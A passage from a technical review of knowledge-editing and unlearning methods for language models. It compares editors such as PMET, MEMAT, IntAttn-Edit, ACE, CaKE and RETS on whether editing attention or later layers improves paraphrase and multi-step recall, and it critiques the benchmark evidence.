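Guo and colleagues' gradient training changes whole MLPs, whereas ROME and MEMIT solve for a change to the output matrix alone. The durability of the trained edits therefore may not extend to closed-form edits like ROME's and MEMIT's, even in similar layers. Other experiments have recovered the original answers after closed-form edits.

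### Disputes over whether the site matters

Guo and colleagues published the final version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues challenged the idea that an editor has to change the weights that hold a fact. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on questions about invented authors and chose in advance where each model would store the answers.

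The researchers first trained each model on 90% of the questions. Then they taught it the remaining 10% while allowing only a random tenth of its MLP value vectors to change. (An MLP's output is a weighted sum of these vectors, which make up its output matrix.) Finally, they tried to remove the added facts by training either the same vectors or a different random tenth. Across four unlearning methods, training the same vectors gave no significantly better balance between forgetting and retention, with every p-value above 0.3. With one method in Llama, for example, the same vectors scored 0.593 and the different ones 0.586.

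This weakens the case for finding the exact weights but doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues' result. The two regions in Lee and colleagues' study were both spread across the whole model, so neither was earlier or later than the other. Lee and colleagues also tested only MLPs and didn't try to make the model relearn what it had lost.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) included a relearning test. The researchers trained invented people's personal details into randomly chosen weights of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the models on other people's details and prompted them repeatedly for the removed details. The models leaked the fewest email addresses after a simple method that changed only the weights those details had been trained into. AlphaEdit, which changes early and middle MLPs, left many addresses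 recoverable.

The advantage did not hold for phone numbers and driver's licences, where SimNPO, a method with no information about the true weights, resisted the attack equally well. The comparison changed both the unlearning algorithm and the weights, so unlike Lee and colleagues' experiment, it can't isolate the effect of location. The details were spread at random over attention and MLP weights in nearly all layers, so AlphaEdit's failure is not evidence against the storage site.

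Studies of side effects also disagree. *CLUE* (2025) reports that methods restricted to located weights, including MEMIT, preserve other abilities much better than ordinary fine-tuning. But in Lee and colleagues' trials, random MLP vectors gave a better balance than the vectors chosen by three existing localization methods. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) suggests that side effects also depend on how a model represents knowledge. With the data and algorithms held fixed, models that represented the unwanted knowledge more separately from the rest lost less of what they were meant to keep.

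Training can also change which components matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked the components behind several tasks while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The important attention components shifted much more than the MLPs did. They argue that choosing components before training looks effective mainly because researchers test it on factual tasks, which depend heavily on MLPs. Training only extraction components chosen in advance may therefore do badly partly because it freezes heads the model would otherwise have started to use.

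A newly trained fact may depend on more than the subject's vector. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) inserted fine-tuned weights into a model only at chosen tokens. Inserting them only at the entities' tokens, or only at the final token, could recover nearly all of the new knowledge. Recall at the final token depended on the attention output matrix and the MLPs. For facts learned through fine-tuning, editing only the lookup layers could therefore leave a second route to the old answer.

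## Benchmark trials of editors that use attention and MLPs together

If a model can reach an answer through its attention heads as well as its MLPs, an editor might work better by using both. PMET, MEMAT and IntAttn-Edit extend MEMIT in this way. PMET adjusts attention outputs while searching for the target of an edit, but it changes only MLP weights. MEMAT makes an ordinary MEMIT edit and then adds fixed vectors to the outputs of selected heads. IntAttn-Edit changes the output matrices of both attention and MLPs.

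### PMET

MEMIT searches for a new residual-stream vector at the last subject token, then makes the MLP output matrices supply the whole difference between this vector and the old one. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PMET*, argue that this target is imprecise, because the residual stream also contains information from attention and earlier layers that the MLP doesn't need to store. They tried searching for a new MLP output instead, but gradient descent sometimes failed to make the model give the new answer. PMET therefore lets gradient descent adjust the attention output too. In GPT-J, an edit takes four steps:

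1. Add an adjustable vector $\delta^a$ to the attention output and another, $\delta^m$, to the MLP output, both at the last subject token in layer 8.
2. Use gradient descent on both vectors to make the model predict the new object after several random openings. ROME's penalty on changes after "is a" also applies.
3. Discard $\delta^a$, and take the old MLP output plus $\delta^m$ as the new value.
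4. Solve MEMIT's least-squares problem for the MLP output matrix in each layer from 3 to 8.

PMET also spreads the change across the layers differently from MEMIT. At each layer, MEMIT divides the remaining change by the number of layers still to edit, while PMET divides it by the square root of that number. The first of the six layers therefore receives 41% of the change in PMET, compared with 17% in MEMIT.

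Discarding $\delta^a$ removes part of what made the model give the new answer during the search. Li and colleagues justify discarding it with a measurement on 1,209 factual prompts in GPT-J. They compared the final token's vector before each layer with that layer's attention output and MLP output, using cosine similarity and the overlap between the top 50 tokens under the logit lens. Both measures changed often in the first 15 layers, then stabilized for MLP outputs but kept changing for attention outputs. They conclude that attention mainly stores general patterns for extracting knowledge, which a new fact should not alter.

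This evidence weakly supports leaving the attention weights unedited. The difference appeared after layer 15 at the final token, whereas PMET edits layers 3 to 8 at the last subject token. A similarity score also doesn't show whether a head extracts a fact from the subject's vector or adds one from its own weights.

The ablation is a more direct test because one version of PMET kept $\delta^a$ and used it to rewrite the attention output matrices as well. The scores below are for 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J. An edit counts as successful if the new object is more probable than the old one.

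| Editor | Edited prompt | Paraphrase | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| PMET | 99.5% | 92.8% | 71.4% |
| PMET, searching with the MLP output only | 98.9% | 89.0% | 71.6% |
| PMET, also writing attention weights | 99.5% | 93.5% | 68.6% |
| PMET, with MEMIT's even sharing | 96.7% | 78.4% | 77.3% |

Editing the attention weights raised the paraphrase score by 0.7 points and lowered the score on neighbouring facts by 2.8. The pattern was the same with 1,000 edits (up 0.7, down 1.2) and with 5,623 edits (up 1.5, down 3.4). Li and colleagues give no intervals for the ablation, but their 95% intervals for PMET itself at 10,000 edits are about ±0.5 points. This suggests that the drop on neighbouring facts is probably real, though the paraphrase gain might be noise.

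Adjusting attention during the search had a less consistent effect, raising the paraphrase score by 3.8 points at 10,000 edits but lowering it by 0.5 at both smaller sizes. The rule for sharing the change across layers mattered far more. With MEMIT's even sharing, PMET lost 14.4 points on paraphrases and fell well below MEMIT. This is probably because $\delta^m$ alone is too small once the editor has discarded $\delta^a$, and the square-root rule compensates with larger weight changes. PMET's lead over MEMIT in GPT-J is therefore a poor measure of the value of attention.

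PMET's lead over MEMIT also depends on the model and dataset. PMET scored 7.2 points higher on paraphrases after 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-NeoX, but only 0.9 points higher on zsRE in GPT-J. In a trial from the paper that introduced MEMAT, PMET did worse than MEMIT on paraphrases in Åguila-7B, a model for Catalan, Spanish and English.

### MEMAT

Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025), in *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, asked whether an edit made in one language carries over to another, and whether attention heads could help. They translated 11,229 CounterFact records into Catalan and edited Åguila-7B in batches of 1,000 facts. MEMAT works as follows:

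1. Insert the facts with MEMIT, in either English or Catalan.
2. Give the edited model each statement twice, once ending with the old object and once with the new one, and record every head's output at the last token.
3. For each head, train a simple classifier to tell the two endings apart from that head's output alone. Keep the 16 heads whose classifiers are most accurate on held-out facts.
4. Learn one correction vector for each of these heads, which the model adds to the head's output before the attention output matrix. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors over all the facts together, with a reward for the new objects, a penalty for large vectors and the usual penalty on "is a" prompts.

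The best classifiers reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, even when MEMIT had inserted the facts in one language and the classifier was given them in the other. This accuracy doesn't show which heads extract answers. The two statements are identical until the answer appears, so the classifier can only use what a head does from that point on. A head that extracts the answer has to act one token earlier, when the model predicts it.

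The table shows the results after MEMIT inserted 1,000 facts in Catalan. The scores use the stricter test, in which the correct object must be the model's top prediction. For neighbouring facts, the correct object is the original one.

| Editor | Paraphrase, English | Paraphrase, Catalan | Neighbouring facts, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1.3% | 9.8% |
| MEMIT | 33.4% | 55.7% | 8.8% |
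| MEMAT, corrections learned in Catalan | 39.3% | 60.8% | 11.5% |
| MEMAT, corrections learned in English | 45.4% | 63.4% | 14.4% |
| MEMAT, Catalan corrections from other facts | 42.9% | 62.6% | 13.7% |

MEMAT improved on MEMIT by more than the 95% intervals, which are at most 1.7 points either way for these scores. The benefit also crosses languages. Corrections learned only in Catalan raised the English paraphrase score by 5.9 points, and when both MEMIT and the corrections used English, the Catalan paraphrase score rose from 46.1% to 52.6%. Gains on the looser test were only about 1 to 3 points because MEMIT already scored above 80%.

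The corrections in the last row give the most informative result. Tamayo and colleagues learned these vectors on one set of facts, then added them to a model in which MEMIT had inserted a different set. The reused Catalan corrections worked slightly better than ones learned on the inserted facts themselves, and the reused English corrections worked slightly worse. In both cases, most of the benefit came from vectors that contained no information about the tested facts.

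Each correction is a fixed vector, the same for every prompt, so it can't make the model answer Rome for the Eiffel Tower and Madrid for Big Ben. That information has to come from MEMIT's changes to the MLPs. The correction can only change something that many prompts have in common, such as how strongly the model favours names of places and people over other continuations.

The scores on neighbouring facts fit this explanation. With every set of corrections in the table, the edited model answered correctly about neighbouring facts more often than the unedited model, although none of the edits concerned those facts. MEMAT therefore probably makes Åguila-7B state facts more readily, whether MEMIT inserted them or they were already in the model. Tamayo and colleagues similarly suggest that the corrections improve the model's use of existing knowledge. They did not test corrections in 16 randomly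 chosen heads, so it's unclear how much the classifiers contribute.

Learning the corrections took 25 minutes of GPU time, compared with three hours for MEMIT's 1,000 edits. The corrections also kept MEMAT's performance above MEMIT's as the number of edits grew to about 10,000, though both editors got worse.

Tamayo and colleagues tested only English and Catalan, which share an alphabet and often spell names the same way. MEMIT computes its key from the subject's name, and its edits carried over less well when the name split into different tokens in the two languages. A pair such as English and Chinese would be a harder test of whether corrections to heads can help.

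### IntAttn-Edit

IntAttn-Edit changes the attention output matrices themselves, using the same least-squares formula as for the MLPs. Liu and colleagues argue that editing only the MLPs can leave outdated knowledge in the attention layers. Their editor measures how much each component contributes to recall and sets the strength of each edit accordingly.

The measurement comes from causal tracing. Let $D^{(l)}$ be the fraction of the gap in score between the right answer and a common wrong one that restoring layer $l$'s attention or MLP output brings back. The balance factor is

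$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_l D_{\text{attn}}^{(l)}}{\sum_l D_{\text{MLP}}^{(l)} + \sum_l D_{\text{attn}}^{(l)}}.$$

If the recovered fractions add up to 0.6 for attention and 1.4 for the MLPs, for example, $\alpha$ is 0.3. The editor solves for an update to each matrix, then scales the two kinds of update by their shares:

$$\hat W_{\text{attn}} = W_{\text{attn}} + \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{attn}},\qquad \hat W_{\text{MLP}} = W_{\text{MLP}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{MLP}}.$$

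If each full update alone would add the same vector to the subject's representation, then 30% of one plus 70% of the other gives the intended change. In practice the updates are in different layers, and the layers between them can alter the lower layers' output, so the sum is only approximate.

Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and edited attention in layers 2 to 4. For Mistral-7B, they set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and edited attention in layers 3 to 6. They edited MLPs in layers 4 to 8 of both models.

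The factor is a rough estimate of how much each component stores. Restoring two neighbouring layers separately can recover the same part of the answer twice, so the sums count some effects more than once. Part of early attention's share may also come from gathering the subject's name.

The next table gives the success and portability scores on zsRE.

| Model and edits per batch | Success: IntAttn-Edit | Success: MEMIT | Success: AlphaEdit | Portability: IntAttn-Edit | Portability: MEMIT | Portability: AlphaEdit |
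|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 100 | 92.70 | 91.66 | 85.10 | 56.25 | 55.71 | 51.44 |
| Mistral-7B, 300 | 87.75 | 84.29 | 73.16 | 56.30 | 55.63 | 45.50 |
| Mistral-7B, 500 | 86.15 | 83.58 | 57.49 | 55.42 | 54.22 | 37.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 100 | 96.98 | 95.43 | 96.87 | 55.04 | 53.88 | 53.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 300 | 93.96 | 91.44 | 94.98 | 55.41 | 53.94 | 53.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 500 | 92.10 | 91.06 | 86.89 | 56.32 | 54.74 | 52.17 |

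IntAttn-Edit beat MEMIT in every row of the results table, by 1.0 to 3.5 points on success and 0.5 to 1.6 points on portability. Liu and colleagues write that IntAttn-Edit had the best success score on zsRE at every batch size, but AlphaEdit scored about one point higher on Qwen2.5-7B with 300 edits. With 100 edits, IntAttn-Edit led AlphaEdit by only 0.11 points.

These trials give single scores, without intervals or repeated runs, so it's hard to tell which leads would appear again if the trials were repeated. If a score of about 85% came from one batch of 500 facts, sampling error alone could easily produce a 2-point gap between two equally good editors tested on different facts. Testing both on the same facts, or averaging several batches, would reduce this error. The lead over MEMIT is some evidence of a real gain because it is consistent, but the 0.11-point lead over AlphaEdit is too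 small to be evidence of one.

The gains were larger on a second dataset, WikiData counterfact. With 500 edits in Mistral-7B, IntAttn-Edit scored 77.81 on success and 45.96 on portability, compared with 72.16 and 43.12 for MEMIT. In Qwen2.5-7B, it came second on success with 100 edits (97.92) and on portability with 500 edits.

In Mistral-7B, AlphaEdit scored 57.49 on zsRE with 500 edits and 38.71 on WikiData counterfact. These scores look suspiciously low, because AlphaEdit did well after 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B in its developers' own tests. The method may suit Mistral-7B badly, or its settings may not have been right for this model. Either way, MEMIT is the more useful baseline because IntAttn-Edit uses MEMIT's formula for its MLP updates.

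Portability scores can also mislead, because a model can score well without having learned the edit. In Mistral-7B, plain fine-tuning scored only about 40 on the edited zsRE questions but 49 on the related ones. Much of IntAttn-Edit's score of 55 or 56 may therefore come from answers that any version of Mistral-7B would get at least partly right.

### Attention-only and MLP-only edits

On zsRE, Liu and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ from 0, which updates only the MLPs, to 1, which updates only attention. Success and portability peaked at moderate values in both models, while higher values slightly improved locality and fluency (a score that penalizes repetitive text).

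Locality may have improved because the edits were weaker, rather than because attention is a safer place to edit. Weaker edits often disturb unrelated facts less. In Mistral-7B with 500 zsRE edits, fine-tuning had the best locality of any method, at 45.75 compared with 34.40 for IntAttn-Edit, because it had hardly made the edits. The fall in success at high $\alpha$ agrees with the MEND comparison by Mitchell and colleagues, where attention edits also succeeded less often.

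The peak at moderate values of $\alpha$ is the best evidence that editing both components helps, but the size of the MLP update is a possible confounder. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.1 adds a small attention update and also shrinks the MLP update by 10%. With hundreds of facts in one batch, a smaller MLP update may reduce interference between them, which could improve the scores even without the attention update.

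Two results make this explanation worth testing. First, IntAttn-Edit's average lead over MEMIT on zsRE was larger in Mistral-7B (2.4 points), where attention got only 10% of its full update, than in Qwen2.5-7B (1.7 points), where it got 30%. Second, in PMET's ablation, Li and colleagues added an attention update without shrinking the MLP update, and specificity fell. IntAttn-Edit shrinks both updates, and its locality on zsRE was 1.0 to 1.9 points above MEMIT's. The two studies use different models and define specificity differently, so this comparison is only suggestive. Running IntAttn-Edit with the reduced MLP update and no attention update would separate the two explanations. The MLP-only endpoint can't replace that test because it uses the full MLP update.

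These trials do not test edits to the extraction heads. Layers 2 to 6 are early layers in models with 28 layers (Qwen2.5-7B) or 32 (Mistral-7B), and IntAttn-Edit does not change the middle and late attention layers that Cao and colleagues found most important after MLP edits.

The benchmark also doesn't test Liu and colleagues' reason for editing attention, which is to remove outdated knowledge. Its scores for success, portability, locality and fluency don't show whether the old answer remains somewhere in the model. An editor could raise all four scores by strengthening the new answer without removing the old one.

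### Earlier joint editors, and the state of the idea in 2026

A 2023 ablation of PMET updated attention and MLP weights together, writing new values to both output matrices with the same formula. Liu and colleagues cite PMET, yet they describe the later IntAttn-Edit as the first method to update both. MEMAT, which appeared about eight months before IntAttn-Edit, also combined MLP edits with changes to attention, though it added vectors to head outputs instead of rewriting a matrix.

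The clearest precedent is DEM (Dynamics-aware Editing Method), from *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024), which updates both attention and MLP matrices by default. It edits statements about everyday life whose answers average 16 tokens. In one example, the prompt describes a person about to get married, and the answer is that they want to live happily ever after. Causal tracing on 2,300 such statements found effects in the early and middle MLP layers and scattered over most attention layers, so DEM chooses which layers to edit for each statement. It compares the last token's vector before and after every layer and selects the three layers where the cosine similarity is closest to zero. It then searches for new attention and MLP outputs together, as PMET does, and solves for an update to each matrix.

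IntAttn-Edit uses tracing to set the relative size of the attention and MLP updates, whereas DEM and the PMET ablation apply both in full.

No new editor that uses attention and MLPs together seems to have appeared in 2026. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* divides recent work on long series of edits into methods that constrain the weights after each edit and methods that use past edits to protect earlier changes. Both approaches try to keep many edits from damaging the model, and neither requires an editor to change attention weights.

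## Benchmark trials of editors that write to later layers

PMET and IntAttn-Edit still write to early layers because early MLPs start the retrieval of a fact, according to Liu and colleagues in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. Editing these layers works when the question names the subject. In a two-step question, the model has to infer one of the subjects and may do so only after the edited layer.

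### How an early edit misses a two-step question

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "The country that Mark Trumbo's sport originates from is". In this example, the unedited model links Trumbo to basketball (he actually played baseball) and basketball to the USA. The prompt never mentions basketball, which is called the bridge entity because it connects the two facts.

Suppose ROME changes Trumbo's sport to football in layer 5 of GPT-J. The prompt contains "Trumbo", so layer 5 receives roughly the edited key and writes football into the vector there. Later layers must then supply football's country. They may fail if the model stores that country only in early MLPs, even though the edit has taken effect.

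Now suppose ROME changes basketball's country of origin to Italy instead of editing a fact about Trumbo. The edit's key comes from the word "basketball" in layer 5. In the Trumbo question, the model must infer basketball from Trumbo's vector, and if this happens in layer 8, layer 5 never receives the edited key. The model then answers "USA" from the information about basketball stored in its later layers. A copy of the edit in layer 15 could still take effect if the vector for an inferred basketball resembles the vector for the written word.

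Early edits should do better on questions that use the edited fact in the first step, and late edits on questions that use it in the second.

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured which layers bridge entities appear in by inserting internal vectors into an unrelated prompt and checking which entity the model then described. In two-step questions that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared, on average, in layer 6.3 at the end of the phrase describing it. It appeared at the final token in layer 13.2, and the answer followed in layer 18.8. These averages cover only the 56% to 68% of cases in which the method detected the entity. ROME edits layer 5 in the LLaMA model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the bridge entity appeared earlier, in layer 4.3, so an edit in layer 5 might sometimes still act on it.

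Unedited models also fail many two-step questions. Yao and colleagues collected questions for which LLaMA could recall both facts but never combined them. The bridge entity was detectable at the final token in only 17.7% of these cases, and first became detectable at layer 21.1 on average. A wrong answer after an edit may therefore come from a weakness the model already had. Multi-step questions are a better test of an edit's location if the model could answer them before the edit, or if experimenters compare several locations on the same questions.

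### Moving a ROME edit through GPT-J

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest such comparison in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. They edited one fact at a time in GPT-J with ROME, always at the last subject token, and varied the layer. They tested the edits on questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-step questions whose answers depend on edited facts. The edited fact was the first step in 240 questions and the second in 359. They included example questions in the prompt to encourage the model to answer without writing out the bridge entity.

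In the table, "direct" means a reworded question about only the edited fact. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 CounterFact edits and gives the share of neighbouring facts for which the model still preferred the original answer.

| Layers edited | First step edited: direct | First step edited: two-step | Second step edited: direct | Second step edited: two-step | Neighbouring facts |
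|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

In the single-layer trials, as expected, moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 lowered two-step accuracy when the edited fact came first and raised it when the fact came second. The rise occurred even though the later edits worked much less often on direct questions. Dividing two-step accuracy by direct accuracy, as He and colleagues do, gives about 5% for layer 5 and 36% for layer 20.

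Edits to later layers generalize badly because their keys depend more on the prompt's wording. The average cosine similarity between keys from the original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 in layer 5 to 0.50 in layer 25. Since the keys are taken at the last subject token, these differences must come from the words before the subject.

Leakage could explain part of the rise for second-step facts. If the edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the correct answer to the two-step question about the tallest building is also Spain. A model that had started to answer "Spain" for many buildings would get this right without identifying the building. Consistent with this, the score on neighbouring facts fell from 76.3% to 65.6% as the edit moved to layer 20. He and colleagues could check for leakage by asking a two-step question about a different building, one that isn't in Spain.

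The *CaKE* study found a similar pattern with two different editors, ROME and WISE. WISE keeps an edited copy of a late MLP's output matrix and switches to it when the input resembles an edited question. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, ROME scored 16.7% when the edited fact came first and 7.8% when it came second, while WISE scored 49.9% and 67.4%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ROME scored 10.6% and 8.3%, and WISE scored 8.3% and 33.6%. WISE's overall lead in LLaMA may come from its different design, but layer depth is a plausible reason why the two editors do better on opposite steps.

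### Copying the edit into six layers

Redundant Editing, the remedy proposed by He and colleagues, puts the same fact into several layers so that one copy comes early enough for the first step and another late enough for the second. The method runs ROME separately on each layer of the original model, then loads all the edited matrices together. Editing six layers raised average two-step accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%.

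All of that gain came from second-step facts, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. Accuracy on first-step facts fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. The score on neighbouring facts fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the fluency score fell from 620.9 to 289.8, which indicates very repetitive text. He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method maintains language quality.

These results suggest that the edited model produces the new object almost regardless of the question. That would help with second-step facts, where the new object is the right answer, and hurt with first-step facts, where it is only the bridge entity. For example, if an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world, a model asked which country the tallest building is in may answer "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France". Another measurement by He and colleagues supports this. They removed the new object from the possible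 outputs and checked which questions the model then answered correctly. Of those questions, the model had missed 55.8% before the removal with six edited layers, 29.8% with only layer 5 edited, and 3.2% without an edit.

The strength of the combined edit is a likely cause. Each of the six changes is large enough to produce the new answer alone, whereas MEMIT divides one change among its layers. Editing only layers 5 and 20 gave an average of 17.0%, so having one early and one late copy did little. The six-layer trial therefore doesn't separate the benefit of later layers from the effect of more layers and a stronger edit. Editing six neighbouring early layers in the same way would be a useful control.

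### IFMET and ACE

IFMET, an editor that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, edits early MLPs in the style of MEMIT and then edits later MLPs using multi-step prompts and an extra set of supporting facts. Yao and colleagues wrote their own version because the original code was not public. Their version made the later edits in layers 17 to 20 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and layers 15 to 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

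They compared it with other editors on two parts of MQuAKE. One (CF) uses invented changes to facts, and the other (T) uses real changes over time. These are the scores for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct.

| Editor | Where it writes | Single steps, CF | Multi-step, CF | Multi-step, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% | 27.0% | 5.3% |
| ROME | Layer 5 | 86.8% | 17.6% | 8.4% |
| MEMIT | Early MLPs | 76.3% | 11.5% | 3.7% |
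| IFMET | Early and later MLPs | 81.9% | 23.2% | 46.1% |
| WISE | A late MLP | 38.2% | 24.0% | 62.9% |
| LoRA on plain facts | Added weights | 66.0% | 27.6% | 66.0% |
| CaKE | Added weights in all MLPs | 90.6% | 57.3% | 81.4% |

IFMET doubled MEMIT's multi-step score on invented changes, and it also scored 25.7% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with MEMIT's 11.1%. But IFMET adds multi-step prompts and supporting facts as well as edits to later layers. Running MEMIT in early layers with the same prompts and facts would show how much the later layers contribute. Yao and colleagues don't report how IFMET affected neighbouring facts or general abilities.

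ACE chooses which layers to edit by examining individual MLP neurons. "Value neurons" directly raise the probability of the final answer, and "query neurons" activate them. In the Trumbo question, Yang and colleagues expect the inferred sport to act through query neurons, which then activate value neurons for the country. They rank layers by the total importance of each kind of neuron at the final token, then use PMET to edit the MLP output matrices of the top layers, leaving attention weights unchanged.

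Yang and colleagues chose layers 16 to 18 as the query layers in GPT-J. The paper lists the value layers as 28 to 30, which must be an error because GPT-J has only 28 layers. In Qwen3-8B, the layers varied with the topic, for example query layers 27 to 29 and value layers 30 to 32. To test the query neurons, Yang and colleagues disabled 100 of them in a single layer of GPT-J. This reduced performance on two-step questions by 46.2% in layer 16 and by 61.9% in layer 18.

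On a filtered part of MQuAKE that the unedited models answered almost perfectly, ACE averaged 46.5% in GPT-J and 58.2% in Qwen3-8B. The paper's headline gains of 9.4 and 37.5 points are over PMET. ACE's lead over the next-best editor was smaller, at 7.9 points over MEMIT in GPT-J and 29.5 points over ROME in Qwen3-8B. In GPT-J, MEMIT beat ACE by 64.3% to 45.3% on questions that depended on only one edited fact, and ACE's overall lead came from questions that depended on two or more.

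The competing editors also did surprisingly poorly on the edits themselves. In GPT-J, ROME produced the new answer for only 64.2% of directly edited prompts, compared with 99.8% for ACE. Other studies report nearly 100% for ROME. An editor that often fails to insert a fact will also fail on questions that depend on it, so ACE's lead on multi-step questions may partly reflect poor configuration of the competing editors. The same problem affects the paraphrase and specificity scores in GPT-J, which were 91.2% and 79.2% for ACE and 66.2% and 70.0% for MEMIT.

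Yang and colleagues also skipped some of the layers that ACE would have edited. Without the top three query layers, the average in GPT-J fell from 46.5% to 38.8%. Without the top two value layers, it fell to 34.0% in GPT-J and from 58.2% to 34.7% in Qwen. Success on directly edited prompts also fell, from 99.4% to 71.9% in Qwen, so the edits had become weaker in general. Skipping the same number of less important layers would have shown whether it mattered which layers were skipped or only how many.

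Another reason to doubt ACE as a test of location is that its evaluation prompts included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. If the model wrote "basketball" before naming the country, the word would be in the text, and an ordinary edit to early layers could act on it. ACE still scored 42.1% in GPT-J without examples, but the paper doesn't give the other editors' scores under that condition.

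### Training the model to use the new fact

CaKE leaves the choice of location to gradient descent. Its developers used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model, in the MLPs of every layer. The main novelty is the training data. To teach the model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, for example, they trained it on plain statements of the fact and on two kinds of invented task:

- One task describes the person indirectly. Three people wear red, blue and green, and the model has to give the citizenship of the person in green. It must first work out who that is and only then retrieve the new fact, which should encourage it to make the fact available in later layers.
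- The other task makes the new fact an intermediate step. A book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to give the page for this person's country.

Yao and colleagues compared CaKE with LoRA trained only on the plain facts. CaKE's added tasks raised accuracy on multi-step questions about invented changes from 27.6% to 57.3% in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, from 24.9% to 61.4% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 53.2% to 65.4% in LLaMA3-70B-Instruct. The training data therefore seems to matter a great deal even when the training method is broadly the same. These trials don't show which layers matter, because CaKE can change all of them. Training on the same data with LoRA confined to early or late layers would test that.

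CaKE may also improve multi-step reasoning in general. The unedited LLaMA model scored 79% on single steps and 27.0% on the multi-step questions. These scores apparently count the original answers as correct, since an unedited model could hardly give the new answers to 79% of single steps. CaKE's 57.3% on multi-step questions is therefore about twice the unedited model's score on facts from pretraining. Training on many small puzzles probably taught the model how to answer such questions as well as the new facts. Testing the trained model on multi-step questions about unedited facts would separate the two effects.

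General abilities changed little. LLaMA's score on the MMLU exam went from 63.8% to 63.0%, and its score on school mathematics problems from 75.2% to 76.0%. But these benchmarks wouldn't reveal damage to neighbouring facts or to other facts about the person the edit was about.

### Writing at the final token

The remaining two methods write to later layers at the final token. Their developers didn't test them on multi-step questions, but the results show how the token position of an edit affects the model's answers to paraphrases and to questions about neighbouring subjects and other relations.

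In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop an edit from changing other facts about the same subject. After ROME changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, the model also gave his football club as Shanghai Shenhua. Edits at the last subject token are prone to this because they take effect whatever relation the prompt expresses.

The RETS editor applies ROME's method at the last token of the relation, usually the final token of the prompt. It rewrites one MLP output matrix, in layer 36 of GPT-2 XL, layer 18 of GPT-J or layer 23 of Llama-2-7B. To keep neighbouring subjects unchanged, RETS also adds keys from prompts with the same relation but different subjects to the keys it protects. After a RETS edit, GPT-2 XL gave Chinese as Messi's language and still placed him at FC Barcelona.

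The scores below are for CounterFact, with one edit at a time. For other relations, the edited model still prefers the original answer to the edit's new object, though this is a lenient test.

| Model | Editor | Paraphrase | Neighbouring subjects | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | RETS without protected subjects | 67.2% | 35.1% | 86.9% |
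| GPT-2 XL | RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | RETS without protected subjects | 82.0% | 23.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-J | RETS | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | RETS | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% |

The version without protected subjects gives the fairest comparison of locations, since it is essentially ROME at a later layer and a different token. Moving the edit roughly doubled the score on other relations, but it lowered the paraphrase score and cut the score on neighbouring subjects by more than half. The linear algebra predicts this pattern for a final-token key. Protecting other subjects recovered most of the loss on neighbours but made the text less natural, lowering GPT-J's fluency score from 618.1 to 542.4.

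This comparison changes the layer and the token together. In a small trial with 50 prompts, Liu and colleagues varied only the layer, keeping the edit at the relation's last token. Performance was erratic in the earlier layers and stabilized in the middle-late ones. They attribute this to the model needing those layers to gather answers that fit the relation.

An edit at this location could help with the Trumbo question. By layer 18 of GPT-J, the final token may already represent both basketball and the request for a country, similar to what it would represent in the edited prompt "Basketball originates from". It is unclear whether the two keys are similar enough for the edit to take effect.

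JEEP, the other method, writes at both tokens. In *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to track the original answer and the intended new one through LLaMA-7B on 10,000 prompts. At the last subject token, the original answer rose in rank in the low layers while the new one barely moved. At the final token, both rose in the middle layers, probably because attention extracts many answers that fit the relation. Early in the high layers, the original answer became more probable and the new one dropped.

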